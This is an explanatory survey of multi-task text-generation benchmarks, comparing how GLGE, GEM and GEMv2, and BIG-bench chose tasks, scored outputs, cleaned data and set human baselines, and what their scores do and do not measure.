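# Multi-Task Benchmarks for Natural Language Generation: GEM, GLGE and BIG-bench, and What They Measure

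## Generation benchmarks and the three main designs

In natural language generation, a machine produces text from an input such as a document, a table or a conversation. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) includes summarisation, translation, chatbot replies, paraphrasing and story writing among the field's tasks. A generation benchmark is a shared collection of such tasks, with data and scoring rules, that researchers use to compare systems.

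Three kinds of task recur in these benchmarks. In summarisation, the input is a text and the output is a shorter version of it. Given a 600-word article about a council that voted to shut a swimming pool after the repair estimate doubled, a system might produce "Council to close Northfield pool as repair bill doubles." In data-to-text, the input is structured data, such as the record (name: Harbour Café; food: Italian; price: cheap; area: riverside), and the output is text describing it, such as "The Harbour Café is a cheap Italian place by the river." In dialogue, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next line. If a customer has asked for a table for four on Friday, a sensible reply is "Certainly, what time would you like to come?"

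### The parts of a benchmark

A dataset is a collection of examples of one task. In generation, each example pairs an input with one or more references, which are sample answers usually written by people. The dataset's creators divide it into a training split, from which a model may learn, and a test split for scoring. They hold back the test split because a model that has learned from its examples can score well by repeating the answers. Usually there is also a small development split for adjusting the model between training and testing. XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, has about 204,000 training examples in one common version and about 11,300 in each of the other two splits.

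A metric is a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that number.

A fine-tuned model is trained further on a task's own training split before the test. A prompted model gets no such training. The tester puts an instruction and perhaps a few worked examples into the model's input and records the output. Researchers call the test "zero-shot" if there are no worked examples and "few-shot" if there are some. The choice between fine-tuning and prompting affects which tasks a benchmark can include, since fine-tuning requires a substantial training split. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a textbook from a university seminar, points out that prompting can yield a meaningful score even on a task with very few examples.

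### Why text is harder to score than a label

In a classification task, the system picks from a short list of labels, and normally one of them is right. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, the score can be the number of correct labels divided by the number of reviews.

That procedure fails for the Harbour Café. Suppose the reference is the sentence given above, and a system produces "For inexpensive Italian food on the riverside, try the Harbour Café." The sentence is correct, but an exact-match test scores it zero. Counting shared words gives it some credit, since five of its eleven words are in the reference, but the false sentence "The Harbour Café is a pricey Italian place by the river" scores higher, with ten of eleven.

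The problem is worse when the system has to decide what to mention as well as how to phrase it. Two good editors might pick different facts from the same article and both write good summaries. Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues (2021), in *The GEM Benchmark*, note that most generation tasks allow more than one correct text, so a correct output can get a low score. About half of the datasets in their benchmark have several references per input, which eases the problem somewhat.

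Good text also has to meet several demands at once. Gehrmann and colleagues list faithfulness to the input, fluency, grammar, naturalness and often variety, and these can conflict. A fluent summary can contradict its article and still score well on ROUGE, a widely used metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference. Researchers therefore still check automatic metrics against human judgement. But human judgement is slow and expensive, which, according to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, is why day-to-day work relies on automatic metrics.

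### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Later multi-task benchmarks followed a design from language understanding, where scoring is easier. *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English datasets. Eight are classification tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one sentence follows from another. In the ninth, the system predicts how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5. Research teams ran their systems on the test inputs and uploaded the predictions to a website, which scored each task and ranked the systems by their average score. The test answers for four of the datasets were private, which made cheating harder.

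GLUE gave researchers a common benchmark just as large pretrained models arrived. These models first learn from a lot of ordinary text and then adapt to particular tasks. A system built on ELMo, an early example, scored 66.5, OpenAI's GPT scored 72.8 and Google's BERT scored 80.2. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for non-expert people. The paper introduced a harder replacement with eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. At its launch, the best model trailed people by nearly 20 points. Systems from Microsoft and Google first passed the human baseline in early January 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*.

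*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of tests that claim to be general, describes GLUE and SuperGLUE as having become markers of progress for the whole field of language processing. Yet neither benchmark requires a system to compose a sentence. SuperGLUE added question answering, but the answers are yes or no, true or false, or a choice from a list.

The most influential benchmarks of the period left out text generation partly because it is hard to score. Wang and colleagues required every SuperGLUE task to have an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement, and noted that some generation tasks fail this requirement because of problems with ROUGE and BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation.

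Meanwhile, developers were building pretrained models specifically for generation, such as MASS, BART and ProphetNet, and testing each on a different mix of tasks, datasets and metrics, which made their results hard to compare. A few multi-task benchmarks included generation tasks, but none focused mainly on them. XGLUE, a multilingual benchmark from 2020, had two generation tasks out of eleven.

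### GLGE, GEM and BIG-bench

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2020) set out to fill the gap with *GLGE* (General Language Generation Evaluation), which stays close to the GLUE pattern. It has eight English tasks, none of them data-to-text. Four involve summarisation or headline writing, two involve writing a question to fit a given answer, one involves answering questions in a conversation, and one involves chatting in keeping with a short personal profile. Each task comes at three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 subtasks. As in GLUE, a system gets one average score and a place on a leaderboard.

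GEM (Generation, Evaluation and Metrics) followed a few months later. Gehrmann and colleagues agreed that generation needed a common benchmark, but they worried that a single ranking might lead researchers to pursue a higher score and neglect what it leaves out. They cited GLGE as a benchmark that could misrepresent systems by focusing on a single metric. This criticism is a little harsh, because GLGE uses up to four metrics on a task, although it then averages them. GEM reports many metrics side by side. Its first version had eleven datasets in 18 languages, and two of the datasets contain no English.

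GEM's organisers called it a living benchmark, designed so that its datasets, metrics and rules would change as models improve. The second version, which Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) describe in *GEMv2*, has 40 datasets in 51 languages. (They count 13 tasks in the first version instead of eleven, probably because they count some test sets separately.) English still dominates, appearing in 28 datasets, while no other language appears in more than eight.

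BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is named after Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Synced (2022), a technology news site, reported its release in June 2022 with 204 tasks and 444 authors from 132 institutions. It was designed to find out what large language models can do and to predict what larger ones might do. Volunteers contributed the tasks, which models attempt from a prompt, without fine-tuning.

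| | GLGE | GEM | BIG-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2020 | 2021; second version 2022 | 2022 |
| Organisers | Microsoft and Sichuan University | Researchers at more than 40 universities, companies and other organisations | 444 authors at 132 institutions, with teams from Google and OpenAI |
| Number of tasks | 8, each at 3 levels of difficulty | 11 datasets, later 40 | 204 at release |
| Languages | English | 18, later 51 | Mostly English, with some tasks in other languages |
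| Method of testing | Fine-tuned models | Mostly fine-tuned models at first; teams submit their outputs | Prompted models, with no examples or a few |
| Scoring | Word-overlap metrics, plus a measure of variety for dialogue | Many automatic metrics side by side, with human ratings planned from the start | Metrics vary by task; often multiple choice or exact match |
| Overall score | Yes, an average over tasks | No, by design | Yes, an average of rescaled task scores |

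### Testing writing and testing a language model

GLGE and GEM test text generation. BIG-bench tests language models broadly, and writing is a small part of it. GEM's organisers made this distinction in 2021, when BIG-bench was still collecting tasks, by listing it as a related project about what models can do with few or no examples.

*Third-Party Language Model Performance Prediction from Instruction* (2024) gives a partial list of the tasks, which range from irony identification and logic grid puzzles to Hindi question answering and fallacy recognition. Judging by their names, two entries, "gem" and "few_shot_nlg", are clearly about generation, while most of the others seem to consist of questions with a definite answer.

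BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, is the clearest example of how short those answers can be. It is a set of 23 difficult tasks that researchers drew from BIG-bench in 2022, and many developers went on to use it in place of the full collection. In the task on Boolean expressions, a model works out whether something like "(not True) or False" is true. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists two possible answers for that task, six for a task on dates and 19 for one on counting objects. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that eight of the 23 tasks have two possible answers and another five have at most five. They fairly describe BBH as a test of general reasoning, and report that the best models now get more than 90% of it right, which a model could do without writing a readable paragraph.

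BBH exaggerates the pattern. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that its creators kept only tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, which excluded any task in which a model writes freely. The full BIG-bench does have tasks that its users class as generative, and it supplies BLEU, ROUGE and other text metrics for them. But "generative" can mean just that the model types its answer instead of choosing one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of unscrambling the letters of a word, a generative task for which exact match is the only sensible metric, because a nearly correct word is still wrong. Readers therefore need to look at the individual tasks behind a BIG-bench result before treating it as evidence about writing.

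Results on GLGE and GEM also need careful interpretation because the texts are short. The longest references in GLGE, the summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, average 58 words. Its headlines average about nine or ten words, and the answers in its conversational task average 2.6. Most outputs of the first systems that the GEM organisers tested averaged roughly ten to forty words. A good result on either benchmark is evidence that a system can write a sentence or a short paragraph to fit a given input, but neither benchmark tests essays, reports or stories.

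## Choosing datasets by expert vote: GLGE and GEM

GLGE and GEM both asked specialists to vote on existing datasets. The votes took place within months of each other, yet the benchmarks share only one dataset, the BBC news collection XSum. Most of the difference comes from the rules the organisers set around the voting.

### GLGE's principles and its ten experts

Liu and colleagues chose GLGE's tasks on four principles:

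- **Diversity.** The tasks should differ in the type of text, the length of input and output, and the amount of training data.
- **Difficulty.** They should be challenging but solvable.
- **Ease of evaluation.** A program should be able to score the outputs convincingly.
- **Popularity.** Most datasets should be ones that researchers already used and accepted, including those on which developers had tested earlier generation models.

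Ten experts, each with several papers at leading conferences, then discussed the widely used datasets and selected six by vote: CNN/DailyMail, Gigaword and XSum for summaries and headlines, SQuAD 1.1 for writing questions, CoQA for conversational answers, and PersonaChat for dialogue. The paper's description of the vote doesn't include tallies.

Anyone can look up the test answers of a popular dataset, so Liu and colleagues added two new datasets, drawn from a search engine, and kept the test sets hidden. MSNews has 151,140 news articles from 2012 to 2020 with their professionally written headlines. MSQG has 220,088 passages, each with a highlighted phrase and a related search query, and the model has to produce the query. These queries serve as the questions and average about six words, half the length of SQuAD's, probably because people type few words into a search box.

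Requiring tasks to be easy to evaluate excluded whole kinds of writing. If a model may write any question about the sentence "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and carries trains between Edinburgh and Fife", it could write one about when the bridge opened, what it carries or where it leads. If the reference question is about trains, the other two get low scores even though nothing is wrong with them. GLGE avoids this by also giving the model the answer. Given "1890", almost any sensible model will write a question about when the bridge opened, so comparing it with the reference is fairer.

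For the same reason, Liu and colleagues left out story writing and replies to a single line of small talk. They included PersonaChat because the personal profile and the earlier conversation limit what counts as a good reply. This selection makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also excludes the tasks that leave the most choices to the writer.

### GEM's proposals, survey and selection

GEM's organisers began by asking everyone in the project to propose datasets. The proposal form had 19 fields, including the purpose of the text, the language and region, the licence, known flaws in the data and the reason for including the dataset. The 35 proposals were more varied than GLGE's list and included Chinese and Hindi poetry, stories written from a prompt, technical support conversations and Bengali image captions. Four of GLGE's six existing datasets were also proposed.

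Members then took a survey, which drew 28 responses (the paper has 56 authors). They rated each proposed dataset from 1, strongly against, to 5, strongly in favour. They also answered yes-or-no questions about strict rules, such as whether to exclude data that requires a paid licence, and gave preferences on more flexible criteria, such as the balance between clean and noisy data. On average, they wanted 12 datasets, with about a third of the tasks involving a language other than English.

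Gehrmann and colleagues used the answers to draw up principles for the final selection. The data had to be openly available. The benchmark should cover several kinds of task, with more than one dataset for each where possible, and should mix large and small datasets. Members preferred clean data, interesting test sets and several references per input.

To rank the datasets, the organisers counted a favourable rating as 1, a neutral one as 0 and an unfavourable one as −1, and took the average. The top three were:

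| Dataset | Task | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| E2E | Describe a restaurant from a list of its attributes | 0.577 |
| XSum | Summarise a news article in one sentence | 0.538 |
| ToTTo | Describe the highlighted cells of a table in one sentence | 0.461 |

These scores match 15/26, 14/26 and 12/26, which suggests that 26 members rated each dataset and that E2E led XSum by only one vote.

The organisers grouped the datasets by task and looked for a combination that respected the principles, rather than simply taking the highest-rated datasets. When two datasets fit equally well, they took the one with the higher rating. They compare their method to the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Suppose there is room for two datasets, and members want both large and small ones. If two large datasets are worth 10 points each and a small one is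 worth 5, the best choice may be one large and one small, even though two large ones would have more points.

This mattered most for languages. Members had asked for a third of the datasets to include a language other than English, but only two of the 15 they rated highest did: WebNLG, which has English and Russian, and MLSum, from which GEM uses German and Spanish. The final list has four such datasets out of eleven. The other two, Czech Restaurant and WikiLingua, must have ranked below fifteenth.

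| Kind of task | GLGE | GEM, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries and headlines | CNN/DailyMail, Gigaword, XSum, MSNews | XSum, MLSum, WikiLingua |
| Data-to-text | None | E2E, ToTTo, WebNLG, DART, CommonGen, Czech Restaurant |
| Simplifying sentences | None | WikiAuto, with the test sets Turk and ASSET |
| Writing questions | SQuAD 1.1, MSQG | None |
| Answering questions | CoQA | None |
| Dialogue | PersonaChat | Schema-Guided Dialog |

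GEM's total of 18 languages is less impressive than it sounds, because all 18 come from WikiLingua, a collection of how-to articles with summaries. The other ten datasets together cover five languages. In the 2021 paper's WikiLingua tests, systems read articles in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese and summarize them in English. The remaining 13 languages supply training data. Across all 11 datasets in that setup, systems only have to write in English, Czech, German, Russian or Spanish.

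### What GEM left out

The 35 proposals fell into seven kinds of task, and members strongly preferred summarisation, data-to-text and dialogue. They left out question answering and tasks with images as input, because evaluating those involves more than judging the text. For instance, a well-written answer can be wrong because the model lacks a fact. The organisers also excluded translation, since WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, already tested it regularly.

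GEM also left out creative writing, because the consensus was that stories and poems suffer even more than other tasks from inadequate evaluation. This partly conflicts with another of GEM's principles, that the choice of datasets should not depend on how good current evaluation methods are. GEM's founders wanted the benchmark to be a place for developing better metrics, and creative writing arguably needed them most. But the first users would have learned little about their systems from a task without any credible score, and the organisers still had to arrange human ratings for every other task.

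GLGE's organisers excluded open-ended writing as a matter of policy, while GEM's members excluded it by consensus, although their own rules tended to favour including it. Both groups said they left out stories because stories are hard to score, but the experts' interests, the supply of data and the licences also influenced which datasets were chosen.

### Cleaning and documenting the data

GEM's members preferred clean data because a model trained on faulty examples learns the faults, and a tester then cannot tell the model's own mistakes from those it learned from the data. The organisers altered more than half of the datasets before release.

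XSum needed the most drastic changes. Its reference summaries are the articles' original introductory sentences, so they often contain information that the rest of the article lacks. For example, an introduction might read "A 43-year-old Leeds man has won the national baking prize" when the rest of the article never mentions his age. A model trained on many such pairs learns to invent details like an age when the article doesn't supply them.

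To remove these cases, the organisers trained a classifier built on BERT, using 500 pairs of articles and summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The classifier estimated the probability that each summary in XSum was faithful to its article, and the organisers kept only the pairs with an estimate above 0.8.

GEM lists about 25,000 examples for its version of XSum, while GLGE uses about 227,000, so the filter seems to have removed almost nine pairs in ten. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. The classifier relied on only 500 labelled pairs, and it will have wrongly kept some pairs and wrongly removed others. Still, GLGE's version rewards a system for matching references that, by this estimate, the article often does not support.

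The organisers made smaller changes to MLSum, a set of news summaries. They deleted duplicates and examples in the wrong language, which made up 0.06% of the German data and 2.5% of the Spanish. They also had to drop MLSum's other languages because the source websites prohibit automatic collection of their text.

Each GEM dataset also has a data card, a structured document that explains who made the dataset and how, what it is for, and what its limitations are. The cards reflect another disagreement between the GEM and GLGE teams. Liu and colleagues supply GLGE's data as ready-made pairs of inputs and outputs, which they consider an advantage because researchers can concentrate on improving their models. Gehrmann and colleagues worry that such convenience discourages researchers from looking at the data at all. They argue that if nobody else will examine a dataset closely, the people who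 put it into a benchmark have to do so and publish what they find.

For the second version, the organisers replaced the original template with an interactive form and added questions about who maintains the dataset and how it differs from similar ones. Twenty of the completed cards list personal information as absent or unlikely, and ten list it as likely or certain. Several of those ten cover data that is entirely in the public domain. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the people filling in the forms disagreed about what counts as personal information, which would make these answers less reliable.

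### GEMv2: open entry and uneven coverage

The organisers of GEMv2 gave up voting on quality. They invited the research community to suggest datasets that were multilingual, challenging or otherwise interesting, received 40 submissions, and applied three requirements:

- The dataset's authors had to consent.
- The data had to be openly available under a permissive licence.
- It had to be possible to present the task as text in and text out. A table, for example, can be written out as a line of text.

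They accepted 27 new datasets and added them to the 13 existing ones. The 13 apparently includes Turk and ASSET as datasets separate from WikiAuto.

The change reversed the earlier preference for clean data. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that the whole research community should judge what a dataset is good for, and that a noisy one may suit research on how to stop models from inventing facts. This position is reasonable for a shared library of datasets but harder to defend for a benchmark, because newcomers may take inclusion as a recommendation. The data cards now need warnings that the selection process used to make unnecessary.

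Open entry widened the range of tasks. GEMv2 includes paraphrasing, writing questions about fairy tales, and turning scientific papers into slides. Some of its outputs are also much longer. For example, its reports of baseball games, written from tables of statistics, are about 17 times as long as XSum's summaries, according to the organisers' figures. None of the 40 datasets is for writing stories or poems.

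Coverage of the 51 languages is very uneven:

| Number of datasets | Languages |
|---|---|
| 28 | English |
| 8 | French |
| 6 | Chinese, German, Russian, Spanish |
| 4 | Indonesian |
| 3 | Arabic, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese |
| 2 | Czech, Italian, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| 1 | 33 languages, including Bengali, Hausa, Swahili, Urdu and Welsh |

Most of the variety in languages comes from WikiLingua, XL-Sum (a collection of BBC news articles and summaries in 44 languages) and a dataset from a 2020 competition in which systems reconstructed sentences from analyses of their grammar. Of the 33 languages that appear in only one dataset, 29 are in XL-Sum. For Yoruba or Welsh, then, a GEMv2 result measures only how well a model summarises BBC news, not how well it describes a table or holds a conversation.

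Scoring is also a problem. The organisers acknowledge that some of the languages have no tested generation metric, and that their software may split the text into words incorrectly. Users can combine any dataset with any metric and get a score, whether or not it is meaningful. English dominates partly because so much of the available data is in English, but adding datasets in other languages is not enough without a reliable way to score the results.

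### Benchmarks for one language or region

Other groups covered fewer languages in more depth. Nagoudi, El-Shangiti and colleagues (2023) built Dolphin, a benchmark for Arabic with 40 datasets, as many as GEMv2 has for all its languages. In GEMv2, Arabic appears only in the three big multilingual datasets. Dolphin has 50 test sets in 13 groups of tasks, and five of its datasets are for summarisation.

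The depth matters because Arabic varies so much. Dolphin includes the modern standard language of news and formal writing, the classical language, everyday dialects, and Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters. Some tasks would make little sense in a benchmark designed around English, such as adding the vowel marks that Arabic writers usually omit, or translating tweets that switch between an Arabic dialect and French. Even so, the standard language is both input and output in 21 of the 50 test sets, while dialect is both in only three.

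Among similar projects, IndoNLG has ten datasets in three languages, IndicNLG has five in eleven languages, and BanglaNLG has seven in Bengali, according to the comparison by Nagoudi and colleagues. IndoNLG covers Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and its summarisation data is one of GEMv2's 40 datasets. GEMv2 has no other source of Javanese or Sundanese, so it depends on regional work for some of its language coverage.

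Ease of scoring also influenced Dolphin's organisers. They say that traditional metrics can handle most generation tasks, and some of the tasks they added have answers that are simple to check, such as adding vowel marks, converting spellings from one alphabet to another, and answering multiple-choice questions. They also combine the results into a single Dolphin score, which is closer to GLGE's approach than to GEM's.

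### Newer multilingual benchmarks

Wide language coverage is still easiest where answers are easy to check. *MuBench* (2025) covers 61 languages, more than GEMv2, by translating well-known English tests of understanding, knowledge and reasoning. A multiple-choice question usually keeps its correct answer in translation, so adding a language doesn't require a new way of scoring. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025), a survey, found that few benchmarks address open-ended tasks, although the great majority of language model applications involve generating something.

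Some recent benchmarks cover the tasks that GLGE and GEM left out. *The Art of Asking* (2025) uses m-ArenaHard, whose second version is a set of difficult, open-ended chatbot requests translated into 23 languages. Translation is a quick way to build such a test, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, object that these translated sets lean towards coding and mathematics, which are not what most people want from a model in their own language.

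Their alternative has 100 open-ended questions in each of 20 languages. It came from WMT, the conference whose work on translation had led GEM's members to exclude that task. Thirty-five of the questions call for creative writing, and others call for texts such as a news article about a new shopping complex. Language models helped draft the questions and adapt them to each country, and people then reviewed the results and corrected unnatural phrasing. Nearly half of the questions refer to a particular language or country. For example, a question may call for an idiom in the user's own language.

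Most of these questions have no reference answer. Kocmi and colleagues had people rate the responses for naturalness, coherence and how well they followed the instructions, and then tested whether language models could give similar ratings. This approach removes the main reason for excluding creative writing, but the human ratings of open-ended answers cover only ten of the 20 languages.

Cost limits other recent projects in the same way. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents a benchmark of five generation tasks in six languages, with only about 500 examples from each source dataset to keep the human rating manageable. It reuses XL-Sum for summarisation. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) deals with rewriting a text in another writer's style, a kind of personalised generation that GEM's founders had named as a future extension. It covers ten languages and began with machine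 translations of English texts. Native speakers typically had to edit 80 to 99% of the items for each language and region.

WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) kept open-ended writing and combined it with summarisation and questions about a document, in 24 languages. The organisers planned automatic and human evaluation, but warned entrants that if there were too many submissions for the budget, each team's main system would get priority for human rating.

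## Collecting tasks from volunteers: BIG-bench

GLGE and GEM chose among existing datasets. BIG-bench's organisers invited anyone interested to write new tasks, and the resulting collection is much more varied and much less even than either.

### The call and the review

The call for BIG-bench tasks went out through a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The announcement, *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, invited people to submit tasks instead of research papers. Each task was supposed to measure an ability that its contributor considered uniquely human or especially hard for large language models. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their own models, and other researchers could test theirs too. The organisers presented this as a way to widen access, since groups that could not afford to train a giant model could still contribute tasks.

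*Multimodal Deep Learning* summarises three other complaints they had about existing benchmarks. Benchmarks were short-lived, because researchers dropped them once models matched human performance. They were also narrow, often testing abilities that models were already known to have, so they could not reveal unexpected ones. And the people who labelled the data were often neither experts nor the people who wrote the task.

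An open call partly addresses each complaint. New tasks can keep arriving, contributors from different fields will pick different targets, and a specialist can write both the questions and the answers. The organisers accepted small tasks so that specialists could write them themselves. A botanist working alone might write 60 good questions about plant names, but 6,000 would require hiring and supervising other people.

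Contributors had to submit a task and explain in writing why the ability it tested was worth measuring. Reviewers then judged each submission on ten criteria. According to *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, tasks had to make sense to people, be unsolved by current models, and be "not solvable by memorizing the internet." Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) adds that tasks had to be new.

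Reported totals of authors and tasks vary, probably because review continued after the release. The original author count was 444, but *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) gives 450, and some later researchers started from 209 or 212 tasks.

In the early results, the best models averaged under 20 on a rescaled score where human experts would be expected to get close to 100. The gap is partly due to the models' weakness and partly to the rule against solved tasks, which had contributors looking for what models did poorly. A collection of ordinary requests would presumably have been easier.

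### Lists and programs

Most tasks are lists of examples in JSON, a simple text format for data, so contributors can write them without programming. In the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, each example has an input, one or more accepted answers and, where needed, a set of options. An invented example might have the input "A ferry leaves every 40 minutes, and one left at 9.10. When does the next one leave?", the accepted answer "9.50", and the options "9.40", "9.50" and "10.10". The benchmark's software sends the input to the model and compares the output with the accepted answer.

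The other tasks are Python programs. A program can react to what the model writes, so it can test things that a fixed list can't. For example, a program could play a customer haggling over a second-hand bicycle, with a maximum price hidden from the model. The program would read each offer, accept it or reply with a lower one, and base the score on the final price.

A program can also look up how likely the model considers a particular answer. After "The day after Thursday is", it could compare the probability of "Friday" with that of "Sunday" without having the model write anything. (The software reports the logarithm of the probability, because the probability of a long answer is a very small number.)

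*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), which describes a method for generating prompts automatically, gives the fullest count of the two formats. Of 212 tasks, 170 were lists and 42 were not. Judging by their names, the 42 include sudoku, a guessing game, a persuasion task and a mock courtroom. These are some of the most original tasks in the collection, but they are awkward to run, and the researchers discarded all 42 at the first step.

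### Subjects and answer formats

The tasks cover subjects including linguistics, mathematics, biology, physics, childhood development, software development, social bias and film recommendation. In some tasks, a model has to find the winning move in a chess position or guess a film from a row of emojis. Others involve Persian idioms, Swahili proverbs, medical questions in Russian and a Spanish quiz about cryobiology, the study of life at low temperatures.

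No source gives a complete breakdown of the answer formats, but two groups of researchers filtered the collection and recorded how many tasks remained after each step. One group was building BIG-Bench Hard, the difficult subset, and its counts appear in *Big-Bench Hard*, an unsigned reference page on systems-analysis.ru. The other group developed the prompt generator.

| Tasks remaining | BIG-Bench Hard | Prompt generator |
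|---|---|---|
| At the start | 209 | 212 |
| After dropping tasks that are not lists | Step not used | 170 |
| After dropping tasks with many subtasks | 187 (more than three) | 127 (more than one) |
| After dropping small tasks | 130 (under 103 examples) | 74 (under 150 examples) |
| After dropping tasks without a baseline | 85 | 67 |
| After dropping tasks not scored by multiple choice or exact match | 78 | 57 |

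At the last step, 78 of 85 tasks passed in one case and 57 of 67 in the other, so between 85% and 92% of reasonably sized tasks with a baseline used multiple choice or exact match.

Some of these tasks still require a model to write an answer. The prompt generator paper describes 21 of its 57 tasks in detail, of which 14 are multiple choice and seven are free response. The free-response tasks include counting objects, sorting words, and changing a sentence's tense. Their longest answers are probably single sentences.

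If those 21 tasks are typical, roughly four in ten of the 67 require the model to generate an answer. Far fewer involve composing a text. Ten of the 67 failed the scoring test, and only two of those, "few shot nlg" and "topical chat", have names that suggest connected writing. The share of such tasks in the full collection may be a little higher, because earlier steps had removed the "gem" task and small tasks with names like "rephrase" and "scientific press release".

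### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same task as a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains that a team of expert raters both checked the BIG-bench tasks and supplied the baseline. They could search the internet while they worked. The organisers reported the raters' average and best scores, which can be very different.

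*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that on multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, the average rater got about 61% right, the best rater 100%, and the best model around 76%. Random guessing would give 25%. The best model therefore beat the average rater but missed about a quarter of the questions, which a well-informed or patient person could answer. The 61% average also suggests that the raters were not experts in every subject. Since they could look things up, their scores may partly measure how long they were willing to search.

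An average score is not very informative when raters' knowledge of a subject varies widely. Suppose five people take a four-option quiz on Norwegian knitting patterns. Four know nothing about the subject and get 25% by guessing, while the fifth is a knitter and gets 100%. The average is 40%, so a model with 45% is "better than the average rater", even though it scores far below the knitter.

In 2022, the best model beat the average human rater on about 65% of BIG-bench tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru, but no model beat the best rater on any task. The average rater's score was also the cutoff for BIG-Bench Hard, which includes only tasks on which no model had exceeded it.

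On tasks about taste or social judgement, the average has another problem, which is that people may not agree with the official answers. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 random items from each of seven BIG-bench tasks and two other benchmarks. They recruited 117 people online, who moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each answer option and then rated their own confidence. Each item got about ten responses. The researchers counted how often a response agreed with the benchmark's label:

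| BIG-bench task | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony identification | 73% |
| Fantasy reasoning | 73% |
| Dark humour detection | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Social IQA (everyday social situations) | 68% |
| Social support | 45% |

In the social support task, where the choice is between "supportive" and "unsupportive", the average participant scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. Participants gave one item labelled "unsupportive" an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100.

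These participants were not BIG-bench's own raters. The researchers also deliberately picked subjective tasks, so the figures don't apply to arithmetic or chess. The figures don't prove that the labels are wrong either, because people may disagree about whether a joke is in bad taste. Ying and colleagues argue that a single correct answer makes no sense for such questions, and that a test of human-like judgement should compare a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers. If the labels are unreliable, beating the average rater mainly shows that a model agrees with whoever wrote the task.

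The best rater's score is a stricter standard, though luck can inflate it on tasks with few questions. If ten people each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, the highest score among them on a 20-question task will be around 77%. The best score is most informative on long tasks, or where one person clearly knows the subject.

*BetterBench* (2024), a set of quality criteria for benchmarks, gives full marks for a human baseline if the organisers state the score and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. BIG-bench does well by this standard for the tasks that have human scores, because it reports two levels of performance, but its coverage is weaker. Of the 130 tasks still under consideration for BIG-Bench Hard when human baselines were checked, 45 had none. The prompt generator's developers lost only seven tasks when they checked for baselines,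 apparently because they also accepted a score for random guessing.

### BIG-bench Lite

Running more than 200 tasks on every new model is slow and expensive, so the organisers also chose a small subset, BIG-bench Lite. Synced describes it as representative, meaning that results on the subset should resemble results on the full benchmark, and canonical, meaning that everyone uses the same subset. Developers with small budgets can therefore still compare their models.

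It provides a common set of tasks, but whether that set is representative is an empirical question. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using about 56,000 results from six families of models. They treated one family as new and used its scores on only a chosen subset of tasks. They trained a small neural network on those scores and the other families' results, then used it to predict the new family's scores on the remaining tasks. They considered a subset more representative when it led to more accurate predictions.

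Researchers searched thousands of random combinations of tasks and found eight that predicted performance on the rest as well as BIG-Bench Hard's 24. Neither BIG-Bench Hard nor BIG-bench Lite, which has 42 tasks if subtasks count separately, was the best choice for this purpose. The researchers also did well by grouping tasks on which models behaved similarly and taking one from each group, so variety seems to matter more than size. As far as the researchers could tell, the organisers had never disclosed how they selected Lite.

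That may not matter much for a quick check on a new model. But a Lite score reported alone is a rougher estimate of the full result than the word "representative" suggests, and other subsets would give a better estimate with no more compute.

### Open call or vote?

The best argument for an open call is its coverage. GEM's members favoured three familiar kinds of task, which many of them presumably worked on. Experts who vote on existing datasets can only choose what somebody has already built, and they tend to choose what their field studies. A collection of odd tasks from hundreds of people is more likely to reveal abilities or failures that nobody expected than eleven well-known datasets are.

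Collecting tasks from volunteers makes the benchmark uneven. The tasks differ in size, and of the 127 single list tasks that the prompt generator's developers considered, 53 had fewer than 150 examples. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on a task with 50 questions will typically be off by about 7 percentage points by chance. On a task with 3,000 questions, the size of one task in TensorFlow's catalogue, the typical error is under 1 point. What counts as a task varies too. After removing unsuitable data, Ye and colleagues had 134 tasks containing 313 subtasks.

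BIG-bench's small tasks add less breadth than promised, because researchers who want reliable numbers drop them first. Judging by the names, six of the 53 involve languages other than English, including Hindi, Persian, Russian and Spanish. Another four were dropped because they lacked a baseline. BIG-bench covers many languages and subjects, but much of the unusual material is missing from the subsets that people use.

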